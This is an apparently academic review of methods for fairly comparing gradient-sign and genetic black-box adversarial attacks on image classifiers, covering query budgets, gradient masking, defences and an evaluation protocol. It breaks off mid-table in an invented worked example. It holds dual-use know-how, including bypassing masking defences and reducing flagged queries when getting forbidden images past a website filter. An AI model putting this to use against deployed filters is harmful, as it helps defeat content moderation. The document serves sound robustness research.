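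One run per image-target pair is usually enough to plot success rate against queries up to the query limit, provided the experimenter records when each attack succeeded. This doesn't work if the attack's behaviour depends on the limit. Square Attack shrinks its squares more slowly when the limit is higher, so a run planned for 10,000 queries may do worse in its first 500 than a run planned for 500. A gradient-sign attack that sets its step size to ε divided by the number of steps has the same problem.

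The query limit can change both an attack's success rate and its ranking against other attacks. When Suya and colleagues raised AutoZOOM's limit from 2,000 to 4,000 queries, it found 17.2% more adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 25.4% more on MNIST. Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, argue for testing attacks with fewer than 200 queries, because real attackers may not get the 10,000 or 100,000 that researchers often allow. With six candidates per generation, GenAttack can complete only 33 generations in 200 queries.

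Curves of success rate against query count can also cross, so the better attack can depend on how many queries are allowed. Guo and colleagues tested a version of SimBA that adds smooth wave patterns instead of changing single pixel values. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, it needed a median of 4,854 queries, against 7,038 for ordinary SimBA, but it succeeded on only 96.5% of images, while ordinary SimBA succeeded on all of them. The smooth version is therefore the better choice when queries are limited.

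### Averages and failed attacks

Leaving out failures distorts query averages too, as Andriushchenko and colleagues found in untargeted L2 attacks on Inception v3:

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, own successes | Mean queries, images that all tested attacks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA with smooth patterns | 35.5% | 651 | 647 |
| Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 |

On the images that every attack in the comparison solved, Square Attack needs about half as many queries as SimBA. It looks slower in its overall average only because that average includes harder images.

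Suya and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing all the queries, including those spent on failures, by the number of successes. For NES on MNIST, an average of 2,544 queries per image and a success rate of 77.5% give 3,284 queries per success. This is a good measure for an attacker who wants many adversarial images, but it depends heavily on the query limit. If the attacker gave up after 4,000 queries, GenAttack's CIFAR-10 failures would add 140 queries to the average attack instead of 3,500. The lower limit might also cut off some attacks that would have succeeded.

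### Costs outside the query count

Tuning the attack also takes queries. If an attacker tries five population sizes on 20 images and each attack takes about 1,000 queries, tuning takes about 100,000. Spread over 1,000 later attacks, this adds about 100 queries to each, but an attacker with only one image uses about 100 times as many queries on tuning as on the attack itself. Tuning on a local copy avoids these queries, provided the same settings work best on the copy and the target.

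Attackers can also use gradients from their own networks to save queries. Suya and colleagues first ran 100 gradient steps on a group of three local networks, then used the resulting image as the starting point for AutoZOOM. This reduced the average number of queries from 1,471 to 279 on MNIST and from 1,117 to 271 on CIFAR-10. The 100 steps took 300 local gradients, so each gradient saved about four queries on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. These ratios leave out the computation needed to train the local networks, and they depend on how similar those networks are to the target. In untargeted attacks on an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, the average fell only from 3,755 queries to 3,748.

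*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks and found that the best score-based ones combined queries with information from local networks. Among those that didn't use local networks, Square Attack was the best random search. Ranking attacks only by the number of queries therefore favours attackers who already have a suitable local network.

### Running time

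Running time depends heavily on the software and on how many images the computer processes at once. In Cinà and colleagues' benchmark, one library's BIM and another's PGD each used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes on CIFAR-10. The two algorithms do almost the same work, but BIM took 692 seconds and PGD took 282.

A graphics processor can often classify a small batch of images almost as quickly as a single image. The queries for a full finite-difference gradient can be batched this way because none depends on the others. GenAttack can score six candidates at once but must finish each generation before starting the next, so its 804 queries on CIFAR-10 take 134 rounds. SimBA's 297 queries take 297 rounds, since each depends on the result of the last. GenAttack could therefore finish first despite using more queries. Attacking many images in parallel can fill the processor with either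 method, which removes most of GenAttack's advantage.

In Bhagoji and colleagues' untargeted CIFAR-10 tests, a particle swarm took 67.3 seconds and 7,700 queries per image, while the grouped gradient estimate took 4.2 seconds and 7,680 queries. Batching may explain part of the difference in time, but the swarm also ran on a separate software package, which could have been slow for other reasons.

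For a remote classifier, running time usually depends more on the network connection than on the processor. Bhagoji and colleagues needed about a minute for 200 queries to the commercial service Clarifai. At that speed, 996 queries would take about five minutes. Ilyas and colleagues don't report running time because they think it reflects the attacker's hardware more than the attack.

Remote queries can also cost money. Guo and colleagues report that Google's image-recognition service charged $1.50 per 1,000 images in 2019. At that price, the median number of queries GenAttack used on MNIST would cost about $1.50 per attack, and the 2.1 million queries that Alzantot and colleagues report for ZOO would cost nearly $3,200.

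### When some queries cost more than others

Counting queries assumes that they all cost the same. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, consider an attacker trying to get a forbidden image past a website's filter. Each query that the filter flags brings the attacker's account closer to suspension. The total cost is

total cost = c × (queries that get the original label) + (all other queries)

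where c is the cost of a flagged query relative to an ordinary one. Earlier attacks either treated all queries as equal, with c = 1, or tried only to avoid flagged queries, as if c were infinite.

An attacker can use up many accounts either by triggering many flags or by making many queries. In Salmani and colleagues' example, a social network suspends an account after about ten violations and limits it to 2,400 posts a day. If half of the queries are flagged, the attacker loses an account after about 20 posts. An attack designed to avoid flags might have only 100 queries flagged but need a million ordinary ones. If the attacker opens a new account each time one reaches its daily limit, the flagged queries use up ten accounts and the ordinary queries about 400.

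Many attacks that see only labels use binary search to locate the decision boundary between an original image and an adversarial one, and about half of their queries are flagged. Salmani and colleagues instead test points closer to the adversarial end, dividing the remaining interval in the ratio 1 to c, where c is the cost of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one. At c = 1,000, binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as this method. In their experiments, the full attack reduced total costs by up to 40% in some settings.

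Salmani and colleagues studied label-only attacks, but unequal query costs would probably be worse for GenAttack. GenAttack starts at the original image and stops as soon as it reaches the target, so most of its queries may get the original label and be flagged. If nearly all 996 were flagged, the total cost would be close to 996c. If c is large, a label-only attack that has half of its queries flagged could make almost twice as many queries for the same total cost. An attacker with a copy of the filter's network could run a gradient-sign attack locally, check the result there and submit only the finished image.

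## What each attack measures about a classifier

A success by either attack proves that a targeted adversarial image exists within the budget, whether a gradient or thousands of random mutations produced it, and one forward pass is enough to confirm the target label. The attacks differ in what a success implies about how easy such images are to find, and in why they fail.

| Attack | What a success adds | Why it can miss an adversarial image |
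|---|---|---|
| FGSM | The gradient's signs at the original image still point to the target after a step of ε | A third class, overshooting, curvature or rounding |
| Iterated gradient-sign | A path of small steps, each following the local gradient, leads to the target | Step size, loss, too few steps, useless gradients or a bug |
| Genetic algorithm | The scores alone are enough to find the target within the query limit | Too few queries, uninformative fitness or bad luck |

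An attack can fail on a vulnerable pair, so its success rate is only a lower bound on the share of vulnerable pairs. Combining the results of several attacks pair by pair, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, gives a better bound. Suppose an iterated attack solves 95 of 100 pairs and a genetic algorithm solves 90. At least 95 pairs are vulnerable, and all 100 are if the genetic algorithm solved the five that the iterated attack missed.

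Strong gradient attacks can all fail on a classifier that is still vulnerable. Croce and colleagues built a white-box attack that finds the smallest successful L2 change within one linear piece of the network, then looks for a smaller one in nearby pieces, rather than following gradients downhill. Their results on several defended models showed that PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack had overestimated robustness, in some cases by a large margin. Only a mathematical proof can rule out adversarial images, and such proofs usually cover only particular images and small perturbations.

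### Gradient masking

The simplest way to mask a gradient is to round pixel values, for example to one of 32 levels, before classifying the image. The classifier's output then changes in jumps, and its derivative is zero between them. A gradient-sign attack that differentiates through the rounding step therefore gets a gradient of zero and leaves the image unchanged. But the levels are only about 0.032 apart, so an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can still move every value by at least one level, and all the adversarial images may still exist.

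In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause this problem, and a way around each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of rounding or numerical errors, for example. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass.
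- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence is random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the long computation.

To apply the first method to a rounding step g, the attacker can evaluate the classifier's gradient at g(x) and treat the rounding as if it had a derivative of 1, since g(x) is close to x.

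Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed to resist white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Five of the seven kept at most 5% accuracy, one kept 9% and one kept 55%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the defences also used. The two defences that didn't rely on masking trained on adversarial images and kept 47% and 15%. The budgets and datasets varied, so these numbers can't be used to rank the defences.

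Defence papers then began to include attacks designed against their own defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still circumvented thirteen more defences whose inventors had tried such attacks.

### When a score-based attack does better

If a genetic algorithm solves pairs that a gradient attack misses at the same budget, the classifier's gradients may be masked, since the white-box gradient attack has more information. This is useful evidence only if the gradient attack is strong. On the undefended MNIST network, GenAttack succeeded 100% of the time and FGSM 42%. That gap alone would suggest masking, but the iterated gradient attack also reached every target. Before blaming the classifier, an experimenter should try smaller steps, more steps, restarts and the logit margin, then look at the pairs that only the genetic algorithm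 solves.

The opposite result, where the gradient attack is stronger, is weaker evidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, on three datasets of small images similar to MNIST. SPSA was weaker on every model except a kernel classifier called the Laplace RFC, and the paper concludes that the other models don't mask their gradients. But SPSA used only 16 samples for each gradient estimate, so it may have been weaker because its estimates were poor. Both attacks could also fail on a model whose scores are stuck at 0 and 1.

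Gradient masking can also depend on the perturbation budget. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress an image before classifying it. One, Hyperprior, resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used approximated gradients. Against another, CRDR, attacks using the true gradients were the strongest or close to it. At ε = 16/255, however, approximated gradients sometimes worked better, which suggests that the true gradients had become less useful far from the original image.

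### Sanity checks

Carlini and colleagues list checks that an evaluation should normally pass. These are the most useful ones for comparing gradient-sign and genetic attacks:

| Expected result | What to suspect otherwise |
|---|---|
| An iterated attack beats a single step | A bad step size, a bug or an attack stuck at a poor point |
| Success rises with ε | A flaw in the attack; targeted FGSM can fail this check even with correct code |
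| An attack with unlimited ε always succeeds | Wrongly applied attack or useless gradients |
| Doubling the number of steps doesn't help | An attack that stopped too early |
| Gradient attacks solve nearly every image that gradient-free attacks solve | Masked gradients |
| Gradient attacks beat images transferred from a similar network | Masked gradients |
| Random sampling finds nothing that the other attacks missed | A weak attack, possibly because of masking |

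Athalye and colleagues had already listed five of these as signs of masking, all except the checks on doubling the steps and on transfer. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating the list as a test to pass. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences of the time failed at least one.

Random sampling is an especially one-sided check. Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images. If 300,000 samples contain no adversarial image, we can be 95% confident that such images make up less than about one in 100,000 of the points in the budget. A gradient attack could still find them easily. In the earlier linear comparison at ε = 0.3, a gradient-sign step easily reaches a target that needs a gain of 100m, but the chance that uniform random noise gains that much is less than 10⁻⁹².

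Another check tests the gradient directly. For a random direction v of length 1, the gradient predicts a slope of v · ∇L, which the experimenter compares with the measured slope

[L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / 2η

*DRIFT* (2025) applies this check to a defended ImageNet network, using ten random directions per image and three values of η. The gradients had a median length of 1.67, and the mismatch between the slopes was mostly between 0.001 and 0.01. *DRIFT* takes this as evidence against masking. However, the slope along a random direction is usually much smaller than the gradient's length. With the usual 224 × 224 colour input, a gradient of length 1.67 has a typical slope of 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004. If the reported mismatch is an absolute difference, it is about as large as the slope itself. Dividing the mismatch by the typical slope would make the check more convincing. Even a perfect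 match would show only that the derivatives are correct, and an attack that follows correct derivatives can still get stuck.

Researchers still skip these checks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) breaks a defence called Sabre after fixing one line of its code. Sabre's inventors replied that they had left out gradient-free attacks because their threat model covered only gradient-based white-box attacks. But a white-box attacker can also run gradient-free attacks, and their main purpose in an evaluation is to test whether the gradients can be trusted. The literature review *Auto-ART* (2026) describes work on masking as "still evolving" and finds no single procedure that covers deterministic defences, random defences and newer kinds of system.

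### GenAttack against input transformations

Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack against three defences on CIFAR-10, each of which alters the image before it reaches the network. Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to remove three bits. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Total variance minimisation (TVM) randomly drops half the pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest.

| Defence | ε | Targeted success | Median queries |
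|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 |
| JPEG | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 |
| TVM | 0.15 | 70% | 5,888 × 32 = 188,416 |

Only bit-depth reduction was attacked with the same budget as the undefended network. It barely lowered the success rate but more than tripled the number of queries. The attacks on JPEG and TVM could change each pixel value three times as far, so their success rates can't be compared with the 96.5% on the undefended network. With the smaller budget, the attack on JPEG might succeed much less than 88% of the time. The budget of 0.15 is also very large for CIFAR-10, where, according to Carlini and colleagues, noise of 0.2 makes most images unrecognisable.

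The TVM result needs the most careful interpretation. Because the defence is random, GenAttack averaged each candidate's fitness over 32 queries and counted an image as a success only if the classifier gave it the target label three times in a row. That rule is strict, but TVM cut the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 80% to 40%, since nobody had retrained the network on reconstructed images. The median of 188,416 queries also exceeds the stated limit of 100,000, so the limit presumably counted candidates, not queries.

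GenAttack doesn't need a usable gradient. On ImageNet it succeeded on 95% of images when the defence was bit-depth reduction and 89% when it was JPEG compression, while ZOO succeeded on 8% and 0%. ZOO had reached only 18% without a defence, but rounding is a particular problem for it because the small changes it uses to estimate derivatives have no effect unless they cross a rounding threshold. GenAttack's mutations are often large enough to cross one.

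These results don't show that gradient-sign attacks would fail. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a defence based on the same input transformations to 0% on ImageNet, using gradients that ignored the transformation on the backward pass. Running an iterated gradient-sign attack with that change on CIFAR-10, at the same budgets, would test whether GenAttack has any advantage for an attacker who knows the defence.

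### Can masking defeat a genetic algorithm?

Alzantot and colleagues call GenAttack "impervious" to gradient obfuscation. That is too strong, because the search still needs differences in fitness, and these can disappear along with the gradient. Defensive distillation is a good test case. It works as follows:

1. Train a network while dividing its logits by a temperature T before the softmax.
2. Record the network's scores on the training images at the same temperature.
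3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those scores, again dividing by T.
4. Use the second network with T = 1.

The second network learns logits about T times larger than usual, so its scores become extreme when the logits are no longer divided by T. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the scores of all but the top class usually rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so did the gradients. Existing attacks failed, but their own attacks, which worked on the logits, reached every target. For random targets, the average L∞ change rose only from 0.16 to 0.18 on MNIST and from 0.013 to 0.023 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no security. The CIFAR-10 change grew by nearly 80%, but it is still less than half of GenAttack's budget.

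Rounding may not fully explain why FGSM fails on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner note that dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T makes another gradient attack work but not FGSM, and say they can't explain why. A single step could still produce adversarial images, however. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports that, at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, FGSM failed when it used a distilled network's own gradients but succeeded with gradients from a substitute network.

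GenAttack sees scores, not logits, so it can't use Carlini and Wagner's solution. The four-pixel classifier shows what may happen. As a rough model of distillation, multiply all its logits by T and recalculate the fitness of the original image and of candidates A and B from the crossover example:

| Image | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 100, exact | T = 100, released code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3.1 | −30 | −300 | −69 |
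| Candidate B | −3.3 | −28 | −280 | −69 |
| Candidate A | −0.5 | −4.5 | −45 | −45 |

At T = 100, the target scores of the original and B round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The released code adds 10⁻³⁰ to each score, so both images get the same fitness. Until a candidate brings the target's logit within about 69 of the highest, all candidates have equal fitness, so selection is random and the population drifts. In the linear comparison, random noise at ε = 0.3 typically changes the target's lead by about 5m, roughly a fiftieth of what a gradient-sign step gains, so drift is a poor way to escape a wide plateau. At T = 10, the fitness values are still distinct, and the search should work.

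The direct evidence comes from T = 10. The genetic algorithm in *A Black-box Attack on Neural Networks Based on Swarm Evolutionary Algorithm* uses only scores, and the paper reports these targeted results for distilled networks:

| Network | Success, distilled | Mean L2 change, ordinary | Mean L2 change, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.78% | 5.04 | 7.93 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 100% | 7.60 | 8.33 |
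| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 99.89% | 2.33 | 4.18 |

So a genetic algorithm can break some distilled networks, but the attack had no fixed budget and made large changes. On CIFAR-10, the changes had an average L2 length of 4.18, well above the maximum of 2.8 that GenAttack's budget permits. On MNIST, the average for the convolutional network was 8.33, which is close to the distance between different digits. Carlini and colleagues put the median distance from a digit to the most similar image with another label at less than 9.

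The attack probably worked because T = 10 left enough variation in the scores and the budget was unlimited. The paper suggests that it worked because it is random and produces a different image each time, but this seems unlikely, since distillation doesn't depend on recognising particular images. Running GenAttack at T = 100 with its usual budgets would test the immunity claim much better.

An attack that uses only labels avoids the plateau. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that already has a wrong label and moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong. It was tested on distilled versions of Carlini and Wagner's networks, where FGSM failed. Converted to L2 lengths, the typical change rose with distillation from 1.7 to 1.8 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10. These attacks were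 untargeted, but a targeted version can start from an image of the target class. The method is slow, needing about 1.2 million queries per image on an ImageNet network. Brendel and colleagues also warn that plateaus can mask gradients estimated from scores, so another kind of score-based attack has the same weakness.

A classifier's scores can saturate even when it has no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies two-class networks that read marks on voting ballots. After training, a small convolutional network and a ResNet-20 often gave scores of exactly 1 and 0, and their gradients were zero. A modified DLR loss, which uses logits, solved the problem for gradient attacks. A genetic algorithm that saw only those scores could not have ranked its candidates. If both kinds of attack fail on a very confident classifier, the experimenter should therefore check the logits before calling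 it robust.

### How the attacked images differ

Two attacks that reach the same target can produce quite different images. In *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks*, Chitic, Topal and Leprévost (2022) examined the 437 cases mentioned earlier in which BIM and their evolutionary algorithm both reached a target score of 0.999. The cases came from 84 original photographs and ten ImageNet networks, and both attacks used ε = 8/255.

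The evolutionary algorithm added white noise, which is spread evenly across all frequencies. BIM added mostly low-frequency noise, which varies smoothly across many neighbouring pixels. When Chitic and colleagues filtered out some of each image's frequencies, BIM's images could keep the target label with only the lower frequencies, while the evolutionary algorithm's images needed almost the full range.

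BIM also changed every pixel, mostly by small amounts, whereas the evolutionary algorithm left 9.3% of pixels unchanged. This difference is probably due largely to BIM's settings. It took five steps of 2/255, and an odd number of equal steps up or down can't return a pixel to its original value. If the directions were random, 20 of the 32 possible sequences would leave a pixel only 2/255 from where it started. With six steps, many pixels could have ended up unchanged.

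Neither attack's images transferred well to the other nine networks:

| Label given by another network | Evolutionary images | BIM images |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 0% | 5.4% |
| Another wrong class | 5.5% | 3.2% |

Making the perturbations up to three times as large eventually let BIM's images fool other networks, though not into choosing the target class. It didn't help the evolutionary images transfer. BIM therefore seems to find some weaknesses that networks share, while the evolutionary search finds changes specific to one network. The transfer check in the list above should probably use images made with a gradient attack.

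The white-noise result is the most likely to carry over to small classifiers, because GenAttack also mutates each pixel value independently, and many of the changes that survive selection will have little effect on the scores. BIM's low-frequency noise is less certain to carry over, because it depends on the network's gradients and a 32 × 32 image has less room for smooth patterns. Chitic and colleagues cite earlier work that found mostly high-frequency noise on CIFAR-10.

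The transfer rates almost certainly won't carry over to small classifiers. With ten classes instead of 1,000, a wrong label is much more likely to match the target by chance. Small networks can also share more weaknesses. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, nearly all high-confidence images transferred between two MNIST networks. BIM's images may still transfer better than a genetic algorithm's, but confirming this would require a direct test with the same confidence threshold for both.

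## A fair comparison, from published examples to a worked protocol

Published success rates for gradient-sign and genetic attacks rarely come from the same experiment. *SoK* (2023), a survey of pitfalls in evaluating black-box attacks, found that papers usually give only success rates and query counts, and ignore how success varies between images and tasks. Papers also define success differently. *Back in Black* (2021) describes each paper's definition by which of three conditions it includes: the classifier gives the image a wrong label (or the target label), the attack finds the image within a query limit, and the change stays within ε. GenAttack's success rate requires all three, while Carlini and Wagner's gradient-sign rates require only the first.

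### Gradient-sign results beside GenAttack's

These two sets of results are the closest published match between the two kinds of attack, but they still differ in several ways:

| | Gradient-sign attacks, Carlini and Wagner | GenAttack, Alzantot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Two small convolutional designs | The same designs |
| Target | A random wrong label | A random wrong label |
| Images | First 1,000 test images | 1,000 random images, all correctly classified |
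| Budget | Smallest ε that works for each pair, with no upper limit | 0.30 on MNIST, 0.05 on CIFAR-10 |
| Cost | Not reported | Median queries, successes only |

Even with all of these differences, the results support the conclusion that GenAttack reaches more random targets than FGSM. FGSM reached 42% on MNIST and 51% on CIFAR-10 with the best ε for each pair, and a fixed budget could only lower those rates. GenAttack reached 100% and 96.5% at fixed budgets. The choice of test images can't plausibly explain gaps of more than 45 points.

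The comparison with the iterated attack is much less clear. That attack reached every target, with a mean ε of 0.19 on MNIST and 0.014 on CIFAR-10. GenAttack's budgets were about 1.6 and 3.6 times those means, so its 96.5% success rate on CIFAR-10 is partly due to a large budget.

The published means give only a lower bound on the iterated attack's success rate at GenAttack's budgets. If more than 28% of the CIFAR-10 pairs had needed an ε above 0.05, the mean would have been above 0.28 × 0.05 = 0.014. The iterated attack must therefore reach at least 72% of targets at 0.05. On MNIST, the same argument guarantees only 37% at 0.30. The true rates are almost certainly much higher, but they have to be measured.

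The linear comparison used earlier gives a rough idea of how much the extra room helps a genetic search. If a perfect set of signs reaches a CIFAR-10 target at ε = 0.014, that target needs only 28% of the gain available at 0.05. With every pixel value moved by the full 0.05, 64% of the signs would have to be right, compared with 82% for an average MNIST target at 0.30. This may be why GenAttack's median was lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST (804 queries against 996), even though a CIFAR-10 picture has almost four times as many values to search. Running GenAttack at 0.014 on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 on MNIST would test this.

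Neither experiment compares how much computation the attacks need. Alzantot and colleagues list Carlini and Wagner's attack beside GenAttack, but put a dash in the query column because they don't consider queries a concern for white-box attacks. Carlini and Wagner chose not to publish exact running times because they thought "an unfair comparison is worse than no comparison". They had parallelised some attacks but not others, which made their L2 attack 10 to 100 times faster.

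### GenGradAttack: fewer queries, or fewer counted queries?

Agarwal and Pope published *GenGradAttack* in 2024. Their attack extends GenAttack by estimating a gradient for each child after crossover and moving the child along it. On MNIST at ε = 0.30, the attack reached 95.06% of its targets with a median of 556 queries.

Whether this improves on GenAttack depends on which baseline we use. The abstract gives GenAttack a success rate of 100%, as in the original experiment, but the results table gives 94.25%. The table also lists a median of 996 queries, the same number Alzantot and colleagues published with their 100% success rate. A new run with a lower success rate is unlikely to produce the same median, so the GenAttack row may combine a new success rate with an old query count.

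Neither attack is better on both success rate and query count. GenGradAttack needs fewer queries when it succeeds, but it fails on about one target in 20, whereas the GenAttack baseline succeeds on 100%. If each failure uses the full limit of 100,000 queries, the failures add about 4,900 queries to the average attack, nearly nine times the reported median. An attacker who can choose among many images might prefer GenGradAttack, while one who needs a particular image to be given a particular label would be safer with GenAttack.

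GenGradAttack beats the 94.25% baseline on both measures, but its success rate is only 0.8 percentage points higher. Agarwal and Pope don't say how many MNIST images they attacked. It can't have been 1,000, because neither rate corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 1,000. Even with 1,000 separate images for each attack, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.0 point, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

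The query count is a bigger problem. GenGradAttack has no access to the network's gradients, so it estimates them by two-sided finite differences. A full estimate for an MNIST digit takes 1,568 queries, almost three times the reported median for a whole attack.

Agarwal and Pope don't say whether their query counts include those used to estimate gradients, but one of their examples suggests that the counts leave them out. The attack turned a 2 into a 3 in 26 queries. With a population of six, the first generation uses six queries, so the attack must have bred children, and the printed algorithm estimates a gradient for each child. Even if each estimate took only two queries, the total would be 21 or 22 after the second generation and at least 36 after the third, so it could never be 26. If the attack estimated a full gradient for each of five children, every generation would need another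 7,840 queries, and the advantage over GenAttack would disappear.

The printed algorithm also discards the improvement from the gradient step, because its mutation step starts from the child as it was before that step. An implementation that followed the algorithm exactly would be GenAttack with some wasted queries. The code behind the results may well differ, but the published description isn't enough to show that gradients caused the lower median.

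### An autoencoder attack compared with FGSM

*Semantic Preserving Adversarial Attack Generation with Autoencoder and Genetic Algorithm* (Wang, Enoch and Kim, 2022) compares a genetic algorithm directly with FGSM on both datasets. The attack uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and rebuilds the image from it. On MNIST the code has 128 numbers. The genetic algorithm evolves changes to the code instead of the pixels, to try to preserve the image's meaning.

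The genetic algorithm succeeded on all of the first 100 training images in each dataset, with smaller changes than FGSM. Both attacks used the same classifiers and images, and any wrong label counted as a success. But Wang and colleagues measured the changes in L2. The genetic algorithm's fitness function penalises L2 directly, while FGSM is not designed to keep it small, so FGSM was likely to do worse on this measure however well the genetic search worked. Compared with two attacks that are designed to keep L2 small, Carlini and Wagner's and the Boundary Attack, the genetic algorithm needed about three times as much change on MNIST.

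That second comparison is somewhat unfair to the genetic algorithm. Its fitness function keeps rewarding confidence after the label changes, and most of its images ended with a score above 99% for the wrong label. The Boundary Attack is designed to stay close to the decision boundary, where smaller changes are enough to produce the wrong label. Using the same confidence threshold for both attacks would have made the comparison fairer.

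The 100% success rate is also for untargeted attacks, so it can't be compared with GenAttack's 96.5%. When Wang and colleagues tried targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, many failed or badly distorted the image. The successful ones were between similar classes, such as cat and dog or automobile and truck. Wang and colleagues left targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 for future work.

The finished images need a separate check for two reasons. First, the fitness function measures changes from the autoencoder's reconstruction, not from the original image, so it does not count any error the autoencoder had already made. Second, one attacked 9 lost its upper part and looked like a 4. Wang and colleagues say this image should count as invalid, although the usual rule counts the classifier's new label as wrong.

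A success rate can also have an unusual denominator. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, evolve the inputs to an image generator, so there is no original image and no ε. They report success rates of up to 35% for digits and 75% for CIFAR-10 objects, but these are shares of all the images the search generated. By this measure, GenAttack would score about 0.1% on MNIST, because it typically makes about 1,000 queries and stops at its first success. Their "target label" is the class the generated image is supposed to show, and the attack tries to lower that label's score, so most researchers would call it untargeted.

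### A protocol

These steps would avoid the problems above:

1. Write down the question, including what the attacker can see.
2. Fix the trained model, the image-target pairs, the norm, the budget and the success rule.
3. Include FGSM, an iterated gradient-sign attack, the genetic algorithm and a random search.
4. Tune every attack with equal effort on separate images, then freeze the settings.
5. Log every forward and backward pass.
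6. Repeat the attacks that involve chance with several random seeds.
7. Save the attacked images and verify them with one independent program.
8. Compare the results pair by pair.
9. Plot success against ε and against cost.

### Setting up the experiment

What a fair comparison should hold equal depends on the question it is meant to answer. To find out which attack is faster for someone who has the weights, an experimenter should give every attack the same limit on passes. To find out how much an attacker loses by not having the weights, the experimenter should make the iterated attack as strong as possible, even if it uses much less computation than the genetic algorithm.

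The attacks should run on the same trained weights, since two networks with the same design and accuracy can differ in robustness. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to publish the exact model they tested. They also recommend publishing the code, because a short paper often has no room for every detail.

The image-target pairs matter just as much. GenGradAttack turned a 2 into a 3 with 26 counted queries, but needed 42,956 to turn a 3 into a 7. Zheng and colleagues found that, across a range of query-based methods, images far from the decision boundary take more queries to attack. Two attacks tested on separate random samples could therefore have different median query counts just because one sample was harder.

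FGSM is a useful baseline because it takes little compute, but it shouldn't be the only gradient-sign attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that its inventors never meant it to be a strong test of robustness. They also consider BIM and PGD nearly identical, so testing one of them and a different kind of attack adds more than testing both. The random search should be the single-image version of the genetic algorithm suggested earlier, with the same mutations and fitness function.

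Equal tuning effort is harder to define, because iterated attacks and genetic algorithms have different settings. One reasonable rule is to try the same number of settings for each attack. Using each program's default settings can bias the comparison, because defaults can differ widely. Cinà and colleagues found that two implementations of the L∞ version of Auto-PGD had optimality scores of 97% and 39% on ImageNet. The higher-scoring one used the DLR loss by default, and the other used cross-entropy.

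An experimenter also cannot safely copy settings from a similar attack. Alzantot and colleagues got their best results by lowering the mutation rate during the search, whereas Agarwal and Pope found that a fixed rate worked better for GenGradAttack.

Tuning on separate images prevents lucky settings from inflating the result. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 settings on 100 pairs, and every setting has a true success rate of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best setting will score about 95.2% on average, but its success rate on new pairs will still be 90%. Testing every setting on the same 100 pairs makes their errors less independent, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

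### Running the attacks and checking the images

The safest way to count passes is to put the counter around the model instead of inside each attack. Cinà and colleagues wrap the classifier in an object that records each forward and backward pass and stops the attack at a set limit. Every call to the model goes through this object, so a similar wrapper would have counted any queries that GenGradAttack used to compute gradients. A batch of six images should count as six forward passes, not one.

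Their wrapper also keeps the best adversarial image found during the run. Many attack programs return only the last image, which may be worse than an earlier one. For a fixed-budget targeted attack, the equivalent is to keep the first image that passes the success rule, and the experimenter should do this for every attack. Otherwise, an iterated attack that enters the target class and then leaves it will count as a failure, while a genetic algorithm that stops at its first hit will count as a success.

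Genetic algorithms, random search and PGD with random starts can give different results on the same pair each time they are run. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack with ten random seeds and reported the standard deviation of each result. They found the results stable overall, but noted that luck can affect the query count more on robust models, where a good starting point or a few good changes matter more.

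A separate program should then load each saved image and check that:

- the classifier labelled the original image correctly, and the target is a different label;
- every pixel value is one of the 256 valid levels;
- the change from the original image is within ε;
- the same trained model gives the saved image the target label.

At ε = 0.05, the third check allows a change of at most 12 levels. The program should share no code with the attack, because an error in shared code could affect both the attack and the check.

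### Worked example: 1,000 pairs

All the numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter attacks 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, with one random target each, at ε = 0.05. Every attack has a limit of 10,000 forward and backward passes combined. The genetic algorithm has 969 apparent successes, but the checking program rejects four because of rounding, leaving 965. The iterated attack has 985 verified successes.

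| Invented data | Genetic algorithm succeeds | Genetic algorithm fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
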